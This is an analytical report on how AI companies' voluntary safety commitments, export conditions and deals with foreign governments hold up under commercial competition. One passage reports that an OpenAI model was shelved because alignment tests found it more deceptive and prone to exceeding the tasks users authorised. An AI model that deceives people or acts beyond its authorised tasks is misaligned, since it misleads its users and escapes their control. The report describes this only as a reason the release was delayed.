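Karnofsky is right about the exceptions, but Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitment was firmer than it was. It opened version 2.2 with the commitment, in a summary that far more people would read than the exceptions. People also had reason to act on that impression. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. If so, Anthropic benefited from a reputation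 for firmer promises than it had made.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, is more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments nobody would follow. It welcomes the regular risk reports and public safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time, though these still rely heavily on the company's own account. GovAI's main worry is that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without putting anything in their place.

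### Rivals' conduct in other companies' policies

Several competitors had already made their promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards they require. OpenAI may now lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's.

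OpenAI's commitment is firmer than Anthropic's when nobody knows how careful rivals are. OpenAI can relax its safeguards only if it confirms that a rival has behaved badly, while Anthropic has to delay only if it can show that its rivals are behaving well.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave itself more discretion than OpenAI did in the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in February 2025. It reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too.

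Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, also makes its commitment depend on what competitors do, but less directly. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if Meta could not reduce the danger. The model would no longer meet the uniqueness condition once a rival offered the same ability.

Google's other change that month went further, because it concerned what the company would help customers do. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list and promised instead to use human oversight and respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google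 DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

| Change | Main reason given | Foreign customers mentioned? | Competition mentioned? | Own government mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
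| Anthropic drops its promise to pause (February 2026) | One company cannot contain the risk alone | No | Yes, between developers | Yes, as too slow to regulate |
| OpenAI may lower safeguards after a rival's unsafe release (April 2025) | The rival would already have raised the risk | No | Yes, between developers | No |
| Google DeepMind may wait for others to adopt safeguards (February 2025) | Some safeguards work only if all adopt them | No | Yes, between developers | No |
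| Google drops its weapons and surveillance pledge (February 2025) | Democracies should lead in AI and cooperate on security | No | Yes, between countries | Yes, as a partner in national security |

Anthropic did not start the trend towards conditional commitments, which bears on GovAI's worry about imitation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their clauses about rivals roughly a year before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic did start the earlier trend towards publishing such policies, and it points out that both companies adopted frameworks within months of its first one. The three companies seem to have copied each other, first in making promises and later in making them conditional.

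### What the wording cannot show

The explanations in the table don't mention foreign customers, but this is only limited evidence that those customers had no influence, because companies publish only the reasons they are willing to defend in public. A company that relaxed a rule to win a contract abroad would have little reason to say so, and good reason to talk about democracy or collective action instead.

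The Pentagon probably did not force Anthropic to rewrite its safety pledge, despite the timing. On the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of the pledge, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, as The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. But that dispute was about a different set of rules, and Anthropic must have been working on such a long document well before the ultimatum.

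Foreign pressure could also affect these policies because they refer to competitors. A careless Chinese developer with a highly capable model could release Anthropic from its second commitment without taking any of Anthropic's customers. Readers could not tell from the resulting decision alone whether Anthropic feared losing customers or falling behind in research.

There is better evidence that Anthropic fears falling behind rival laboratories than that it fears losing export sales. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's 2026 prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless AI speeds up its own research. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company worried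 mainly about exports would have more reason to loosen its filters, but Anthropic left them in place when it rewrote its safety policy.

### How well companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to check compliance. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, protect their weights from theft and label AI-generated content. The researchers broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company met them.

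The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Some of the 16 companies, including Apple and Adobe, do not mainly sell advanced models, so the average is a poor guide to the companies that do. Because the study scored each company only once, it cannot show whether compliance was getting better or worse, or whether foreign sales affected it.

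In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, graded eight companies, including Chinese developers, on their safety practices in general. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. DeepSeek and Z.ai received a D and Alibaba a D−, but the American companies Meta and xAI also received a D. American developers mostly cannot sell to Chinese customers, yet the gap among the American companies was about as wide as the gap between the best of them and the Chinese companies.

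At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to define the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more developers joined later.

By December 2025, 12 companies had published such a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All 12 had signed in Seoul, so eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework ten months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories: Z.ai (then called Zhipu), MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had never signed.

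The French developer Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and the American company IBM were also missing from METR's list, while Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates were on it, so the division is not between China and everyone else. Still, the Chinese gap means that a foreign buyer choosing between an American model and a Chinese one will often be choosing between a seller with a published framework and one without.

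Publishing a framework fulfils only part of the promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report some weeks later. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Anthropic's rewrite raises a more basic problem, because the company may now go ahead with a model on the grounds that a competitor would. That is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep tolerable, which made no exception for careless rivals.

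Counting frameworks will also become a worse measure of voluntary restraint, because California, New York and the EU have begun to require large developers to publish them. A company's legally required framework may promise less than its voluntary one. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that its legal compliance framework contains no binding rules on how it uses models internally. Voluntary policies also have enforcement problems. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers will check whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

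### Decisions that cost the seller something

Giving up money for safety is better evidence of a company's commitment than publishing a promise. Amodei's list of such decisions, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes strict filters on biology questions, the delayed release of the Mythos model and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic has kept this last commitment, a safety condition on exports, while weakening its promises about its own AI development. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

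In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters quoted its safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. Competitors were releasing new models that autumn, so OpenAI had a clear commercial reason to release it.

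OpenAI also had a commercial reason to stop, because these faults would have hurt its own customers as well as the public. The delay was short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The case shows that competition does not always override a safety test. It is much weaker evidence that companies will keep rules that protect other people from their customers, such as a ban on surveillance.

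The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Some customers would have paid for the lost ability, since security firms use the same skills to find weaknesses before criminals do. Moonshot had made no promise in Seoul that required it to remove the material.

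Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over its previous model, which had scored 33%, and still released a far more capable hacking tool. Its motives are unclear, and it may have wanted to reassure foreign buyers, satisfy Chinese regulators or simply prevent harm. But the method suits Kimi K3.1 Pro, which became an open-weight model on November 4, because training missing knowledge back into a model takes more work than removing its refusals.

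## How rival sellers treat Chinese-owned companies

Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies is easier to assess than most costly safety decisions because its main American rivals, OpenAI and Google, chose differently. All three operate under US law and could sell to the same Chinese technology groups. If one of those groups tries to buy through its Singapore office, Anthropic's rules exclude it, while OpenAI and Google may accept it.

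### The ban and its cost

Until September 2025, sellers restricted access mainly by customers' location. OpenAI had blocked access from China in July 2024, according to The Star's *China is spending billions to become an AI superpower* (2025), and Anthropic's terms also excluded customers there. A Chinese company could still buy through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic then began to consider ownership as well, and now refuses any organisation controlled by owners in an unsupported region, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. For example, it would refuse a Singapore firm owned by a Dutch holding company if a Chinese company owned the holding company.

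Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate. A subsidiary abroad could use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military. It could also train another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities, a practice called distillation, and then compete with American and allied companies. Military use is a safety concern, but the worries about copying and competition are also about Anthropic's own sales.

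Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the ban would reduce revenue by "low hundreds of millions of dollars". If that means $100 million to $300 million a year, it was about 2–5% of Anthropic's revenue, which was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or $5.6 billion at an annual rate. Fortune reported from the company's securities filing that quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion by the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the same loss would be less than half a percent of annual revenue.

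The later percentage probably understates the ban's cost, because Chinese demand would have grown as well. If Chinese-owned customers had kept their share of sales, Anthropic would now be giving up roughly $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion a year. But some of the banned customers kept paying for Claude by other routes, so the real loss may be smaller than either estimate.

Anthropic could clearly afford the ban. In the week it made the decision, it also announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. A developer with less money might find it much harder to give up 5% of sales.

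Anthropic also gave up less revenue by refusing Chinese companies than a market of China's size would normally provide, because China's rules on sending data abroad limit how companies can use foreign models. The rules stop companies from building consumer apps on foreign models that run in foreign data centres, but allow them to use such models for internal research and development, as 최 explains in *中 앤트, 클로드 몰래 쓰다 딱 걸렸다* for the Korean news agency Newspim. Refusing companies from a large market without such rules would probably cost Anthropic far more, so this case doesn't show that it would do so.

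### What OpenAI and Google allow

In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of businesses it accuses of links to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added Alibaba in June, and the company is suing to be removed, calling the decision "arbitrary and capricious".

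The sales were legal. US law restricted access to certain frontier models but did not generally forbid selling AI services to Chinese companies, even those on the list, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that companies based in China should not get the most advanced models, wherever they connect from.

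OpenAI replied that it blocks direct access from mainland China but lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it added in a statement quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. Google said its services are available in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and argued that geographic limits alone cannot stop this kind of copying because sophisticated users get around them.

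There is a reasonable safety argument for OpenAI's approach, because ownership is a crude guide to what a customer will do, and a seller can monitor a customer who signs up openly more easily than one who uses a false name. But as recently as June, OpenAI had suspended access for users affiliated with Alibaba (a description that may or may not include the Singapore subsidiary) because it suspected them of distillation, and had reported the matter to the US government.

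The suspension shows that OpenAI's monitoring could catch suspicious behaviour, but a seller that relies on monitoring acts only after a customer may have copied something. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes that OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted it. Outsiders would therefore have had little chance to judge how well the approach was working.

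| Seller | Chinese-owned company in Singapore | Main reason given | Known changes since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused if Chinese owners control it | Chinese law can compel it to help the state | Stricter enforcement of the same rule |
| OpenAI | Accepted in some cases | Safeguards and monitoring matter more than nationality | Broader ban on distillation; approval for services that resell direct access |
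| Google | Accepted under the usual terms | Geographical limits cannot stop distillation by themselves | None |

### How far the ban worked

Ten months after Anthropic announced the ban, employees of large Chinese companies were still using Claude. The Financial Times found that Ant, a financial technology company, had given staff corporate accounts through its Singapore business. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that some companies used foreign subsidiaries to buy access to Claude from cloud providers. These practices violated Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law.

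Resale made the ban harder to enforce. Microsoft sold access to Chinese companies with Singapore entities, and engineers in mainland China could then use Claude over their employers' internal networks. According to 최, Microsoft said that Anthropic monitors the use of its models and enforces its terms with Microsoft's support. Microsoft was therefore leaving enforcement to Anthropic, even though Microsoft knew the buyers best and Anthropic had no direct sale to check.

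Other users got around the ban through unofficial resellers, which pass requests along from accounts registered abroad. Large Chinese AI companies mostly avoided these services because the operators might store their prompts or sell them to competitors.

The most serious alleged evasion involved fraudulent accounts. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 of them to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. Alibaba declined to comment, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of "Illicitly" Accessing AI Models*.

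By September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation, and it blamed Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its Kimi K3 model's performance and credits changes to the model's design. The higher total may partly reflect better detection, so evasion may not have grown. Either way, an ownership rule has little effect unless the seller can find out who its customers really are.

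Anthropic responded by tightening its checks. It asked the holders of some suspicious accounts for government identity documents, acted against unofficial resellers and looked for technical signs that a user was in China. OpenAI's checks were less strict, so ChatGPT was easier to reach from China.

One of Anthropic's methods caused a backlash after developers found, at the end of June, that its programming tool Claude Code contained hidden code that inspected users' settings and marked the requests sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee described the code as an experiment begun in March to stop account abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He wrote that the company had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the code, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba to ban employees using Claude Code from July 10*.

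Within days, Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code at work from July 10. In *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026), Shen, who writes for the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, quotes an internal notice that listed the tool as high-risk software because of "back-door risks". AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that staff were to use Qoder, Alibaba's own programming tool, instead.

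Anthropic had already barred Alibaba from using Claude Code when Alibaba told its employees not to use it. Alibaba's order suggests that some of them had been using it anyway, and the order may have done more to stop them than Anthropic's rule had. Alibaba also had reasons besides security, since Anthropic had publicly accused it of copying the month before and the order directed its programmers to an Alibaba product.

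The hidden code could also hurt Anthropic outside China. A bank in Germany or a ministry in Brazil has no reason to fear the ownership rule, but it may worry about software that secretly reports on its users. Covert enforcement therefore gives foreign customers a reason to prefer a supplier with looser conditions. No evidence yet shows how many customers, if any, Anthropic lost this way.

### Whether rivals followed

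In July 2026 Anthropic described itself as the only frontier company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their subsidiaries outside China. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have adopted a rule based on ownership since then, even after newspapers in several countries reported their sales in Singapore.

A stricter OpenAI usage policy took effect on November 20. It forbids anyone to use the company's models or their answers to train a competing system, or to commission others to do so. According to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026), OpenAI announced the changes after disclosing a coordinated attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It recorded 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 accounts on July 24 and 25, and later found a related group of over 15,000 users.

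Competition has therefore made the sellers' rules more alike on distillation, where a breach hurts the seller directly, but left them different on ownership. This fits the theoretical prediction that companies will defend most firmly the conditions that protect their own business. OpenAI sees a Chinese-owned company that wants to analyse sales figures in Singapore as simply a paying customer, and refusing it would lose revenue for a benefit that OpenAI doubts exists.

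Anthropic has not relaxed its ban to match its rivals either, even though they have spent more than a year serving the customers it refused. Most of Anthropic's customers aren't Chinese-owned and have no reason to leave over the ban, so it doesn't face the dilemma in the two-seller example, where the careful company loses nearly all its sales. A condition that annoys customers everywhere, such as the 30-day data retention rule, is much harder to keep, and Anthropic changed that rule within months.

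The US government has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach, though for chips rather than models. Chinese companies had been renting computing power in Southeast Asia from advanced chips that they could not legally import. A rule that the Commerce Department announced on November 16 requires data centres anywhere in the world to have a US licence to supply large amounts of such computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after US curbs* (2026).

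Data centres in Singapore will have to check who directly and indirectly owns their clients, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. If Washington applied the same test to AI models, as McGuire wants, OpenAI and Google would have to follow Anthropic regardless of commercial incentives. Anthropic would also stop losing Chinese-owned customers to its American rivals, so it has a commercial reason to favour such a law.

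### Whether the ban reduced harm

The comparison provides much weaker evidence on whether the stricter rule made anyone safer. Anthropic feared that Chinese companies would pass Claude's abilities to the military or the intelligence services. Nobody has published evidence that similar transfers happened through OpenAI's or Google's Singapore customers, or that Anthropic's ban prevented them. Such evidence would be hard to find because companies would probably keep this kind of help to their government secret.

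Anthropic's motives don't settle the question either. The ban limits copying by competitors, and US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars. The ban also fits the company's June letter, which asked Washington to keep controls on advanced chips, punish companies that distil American models, and clarify competition law so that developers could share more information about distillation.

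If Anthropic hoped the ban would earn it goodwill in Washington, it has gained little. Less than two weeks before news of the letter broke, the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. A rule that a company chooses for selfish reasons can still protect the public, but a rule that also serves the company's interests is weaker evidence that the company would make a sacrifice purely for safety.

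Chinese buyers also had other options. When OpenAI cut off China in 2024, programmers there switched to open models, at first mostly Meta's. By June 2026 they had Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which nearly matched leading American models at programming for a fraction of the price. Yet companies went to some trouble to keep using Claude, which suggests that it was still better than the substitutes for their most demanding work.

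The best evidence of a real effect concerns distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The report, which the Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, says the safeguards have also slowed Moonshot. The new limits on computing power could cause further delays, and it will soon be difficult to separate their effect from that of the safeguards.

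These delays are weak evidence for the ownership ban, because OpenAI's safeguards also contributed to them and OpenAI has no such ban. Detecting and blocking suspicious accounts seems to have mattered more than the rule about who owns the customer. Slower Chinese development also benefits safety only indirectly. Anthropic argues that models built by distillation often lack safeguards, but a delay of a few months just postpones that danger.

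*US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*, a cash.ch article citing Reuters, also reports an insider's claim that Moonshot now distills Google's and Meta's models more because Claude and ChatGPT have become harder to access. Neither Google nor Meta could be reached for comment. If the insider is right, Moonshot responded to two American companies' safeguards by turning more to two others' models, which supports the replacement argument. Moonshot still lost time, so the replacements were probably less useful to it than Claude and ChatGPT.

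## What developers have required of foreign governments

Foreign governments have more bargaining power than most customers, and they rarely publish the AI contracts they sign. The public learns about these contracts from press releases, in which the seller describes its own conditions, and from leaks, which usually come from people who think something has gone wrong. When a ministry accepts a condition and obeys it, nobody has a reason to leak. Failures are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases. That makes the cases unsuitable for calculating a failure rate, but they can show what sellers asked for, what buyers wanted instead, and how much a seller could do once a buyer broke the rules.

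### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and attached some of the strictest conditions any AI seller is known to have placed on a foreign partner. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, so a contract with G42 is close to a contract with the state.

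The conditions are in an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which, despite its name, is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. Microsoft (2024) said it had developed the agreement in close consultation with both governments. Deccan Herald's *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes the main terms. G42 agreed to stop using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and to ask permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. G42 may not use the technology for surveillance, and Microsoft may audit what G42 does.

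G42 must also find out who is using Microsoft's technology and prevent Chinese firms from training AI models with it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties, enforce them through arbitration in London and seize assets in many countries. These remedies are much stronger than those in Anthropic's standard terms, which contain no fine.

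In return, G42 got computing power from advanced chips that required an American export licence for sale in the UAE. A possible second phase would include exporting model weights. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that weights could not yet be encrypted while in use, and that the company was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data centre with restricted access.

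Microsoft owed these terms to the US government rather than to its own bargaining power. The Biden administration largely arranged the deal to draw G42 away from China, and Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security. G42 couldn't have escaped the conditions by going to another American company, which would have needed the same licences. This weakened the usual threat to buy elsewhere, at least for the best chips.

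The government's interest also shaped the conditions, which mainly protect American technology from China. Only the ban on using Microsoft's products for surveillance would clearly protect people in the UAE, and it doesn't stop surveillance that uses other technology. G42 works on surveillance, and part of the country's domestic surveillance system runs on Chinese technology.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the agreement works. The companies had not published the agreement's safeguards by May 2024. That July, the House China Select Committee wanted an official intelligence assessment before the deal went ahead. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that the two companies had built a "strong compliance infrastructure". Microsoft's summary of the agreement lists cybersecurity, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks, but doesn't mention surveillance.

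No audit finding or penalty appears to have been made public. The most serious allegation against G42 concerns events before the agreement. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). If true, the allegation explains why Washington wanted conditions, but it is not evidence of whether G42 has kept them.

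Microsoft's relationship with the UAE has meanwhile grown. Its first licences let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, and licences approved in September 2025 allowed another 60,400. Semafor's *Microsoft deepens AI ties with UAE to automate government work* (2026) found that by July 2026 Microsoft's Copilot assistant was on the computers of 35,000 Abu Dhabi government employees.

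The US government still has the most leverage. Just Security reports that the Commerce Department attached its own "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to chip sales in the UAE. G42's authorisation to receive chips lapses in April 2027 unless it has "become an American company". Microsoft's agreement with G42 is therefore poor evidence that a developer could win similar terms from a foreign state without its own government's help.

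### Stargate UAE and the government's ChatGPT

In May 2025 OpenAI chose the UAE for the first partnership in its OpenAI for Countries programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, developed with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The UAE would also invest in OpenAI's American data centres and make ChatGPT available nationwide.

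Earlier that month OpenAI had presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defined partly as preventing governments from using AI to "amass control". OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it would hold a government to that.

The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* argues that partnering with the UAE contradicts the promise of “democratic AI”, because the UAE is an authoritarian state that already uses AI to monitor critics and activists. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, told the publication that tools in people's own languages could be valuable, but working with states raises the question of how to protect human rights against government demands.

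One such demand became public on February 6, 2026, when Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the two companies were building a version for the UAE's government that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would make the changes by further training an existing model. The public would keep the global version, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content.

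The same day, OpenAI published its policy on adapting models to particular countries, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). Some of the policy's rules apply to every deployment, and others only to products that OpenAI itself offers to consumers.

| Rules for every deployment, including government ones | Rules only for OpenAI's own consumer products |
|---|---|
| Models must not enable severe harms such as violence, persecution or mass surveillance | Local versions may change the language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts |
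| Nobody may use the models for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life | Users must be told what kind of information has been removed for legal reasons, and why |
| OpenAI will safeguard people's privacy when they use its models | Users must have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to safety |

The rule about facts is the one a chatbot that favours the monarchy would most obviously break, but it probably doesn't apply to a version made for officials. If so, OpenAI could supply a chatbot that gives the government's political line without breaking its own policy, unless the chatbot manipulated people or eroded civic participation. A civil servant who asked about a banned political group might get only the official view, without being told that anything had been left out.

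A slanted chatbot used only by a ministry's own staff might change little, because governments have always been able to give their staff slanted briefings. It could do more harm if officials relied on it for decisions about dissidents, or if ministries used it to answer the public.

The policy could allow what the buyer reportedly wanted, but this does not prove that OpenAI wrote it for the UAE. OpenAI officials spoke to Albergotti for his article, and the company may have published the policy because it knew the article was coming. He also mentions the competitive risk that users may turn to open-source chatbots that run locally without restrictions. That risk would apply in any country with strict censorship.

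OpenAI and its partners have delivered much less than they announced. By October 2026 the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, although The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said progress was unclear. Iranian strikes had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video in April. The UAE has since been redesigning the larger campus that contains Stargate as a network of smaller, better-defended sites.

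In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI, covering government services, energy, investment and education. Only one pilot was running (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*). The pilot helps the emirate's food safety authority check imports against regulations. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment to the rule it is based on (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). A five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary will spread OpenAI's technology more widely.

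A safety condition is easy to keep when the subject is food imports, because the ministry and the seller both want accurate answers. None of the four agreements is for the chatbot that Albergotti described, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced that chatbot's release. The disputed part of the policy therefore remains untested. Because the pilot runs on computers in the UAE, OpenAI may depend on its partner for access if it later has to investigate a more sensitive use.

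### Taking the Gulf's money

Gulf states also invest in the companies that sell to them, which gives companies that need the money a second reason not to offend these governments. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti noted that the emirate could be crucial to chief executive Sam Altman's effort to raise a further $50 billion for OpenAI.

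In a July 2025 memo to staff that WIRED obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although the returns would probably enrich "dictators". He disliked this, but thought it very hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and said Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

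Amodei distinguished investment from infrastructure. Anthropic had argued against large AI data centres in the Gulf because they could put powerful hardware under authoritarian control, but it now wanted purely financial stakes that gave investors no such control. He blamed competition for the change, writing that rivals were willing to go much further and that Anthropic had failed to prevent this through collective action.

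Amodei expected the memo to draw accusations of hypocrisy. A year earlier, according to CNBC, Anthropic had refused Saudi money on national security grounds. A stronger objection is that investors can have influence without votes. Amodei conceded that the prospect of money in later funding rounds could give them some soft power. A company hoping for more money may avoid offending an investor without being told to, and outsiders would find this almost impossible to detect.

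In Anthropic's defence, a small financial stake gives a government neither chips nor model weights, and refusing it would leave more money for less careful rivals. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025, and MGX joined another in February 2026. No public evidence shows that either investor got Anthropic to change its conditions. The memo does show a developer lowering one of its standards under foreign financial pressure, but it needed the money to build better models because it was racing other developers, and the Gulf could provide it.

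### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In September 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, the Israeli military's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. This is the best-documented case of a seller enforcing a condition against a foreign state. The unit's plan to move intelligence material onto Microsoft's Azure cloud followed a 2021 meeting between its commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which reprints The Guardian's reporting. The unit stored as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted Palestinian phone calls in a Dutch data centre. Microsoft says that Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit intended to store.

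Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and its AI code of conduct requires human oversight. Yet Microsoft's first review, for which it interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm, found no breach.

Microsoft opened its second review nine days after The Guardian published its article on August 6, and announced on September 25 that it had disabled the services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked the newspaper because its sources had information Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

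Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that those privacy commitments kept the company and its lawyers out of the military's files throughout the investigation. A hospital or a bank would want the same privacy, but it prevents the seller from knowing whether an intelligence agency is using its storage to spy on a whole population.

Unit 8200 seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, more than a month before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to The Guardian's request for comment. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft's cut-off mainly changed which American company held the recordings, which is consistent with the replacement argument.

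The decision may also have cost Microsoft business. According to a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), Israeli defence units have moved large parts of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and the defence ministry wants a smaller contract with Microsoft when the current one expires at the end of 2026. That would leave Microsoft mainly with simpler products such as desktop software. Some of this work might have moved anyway, because Amazon and Google hold Israel's main government cloud contract.

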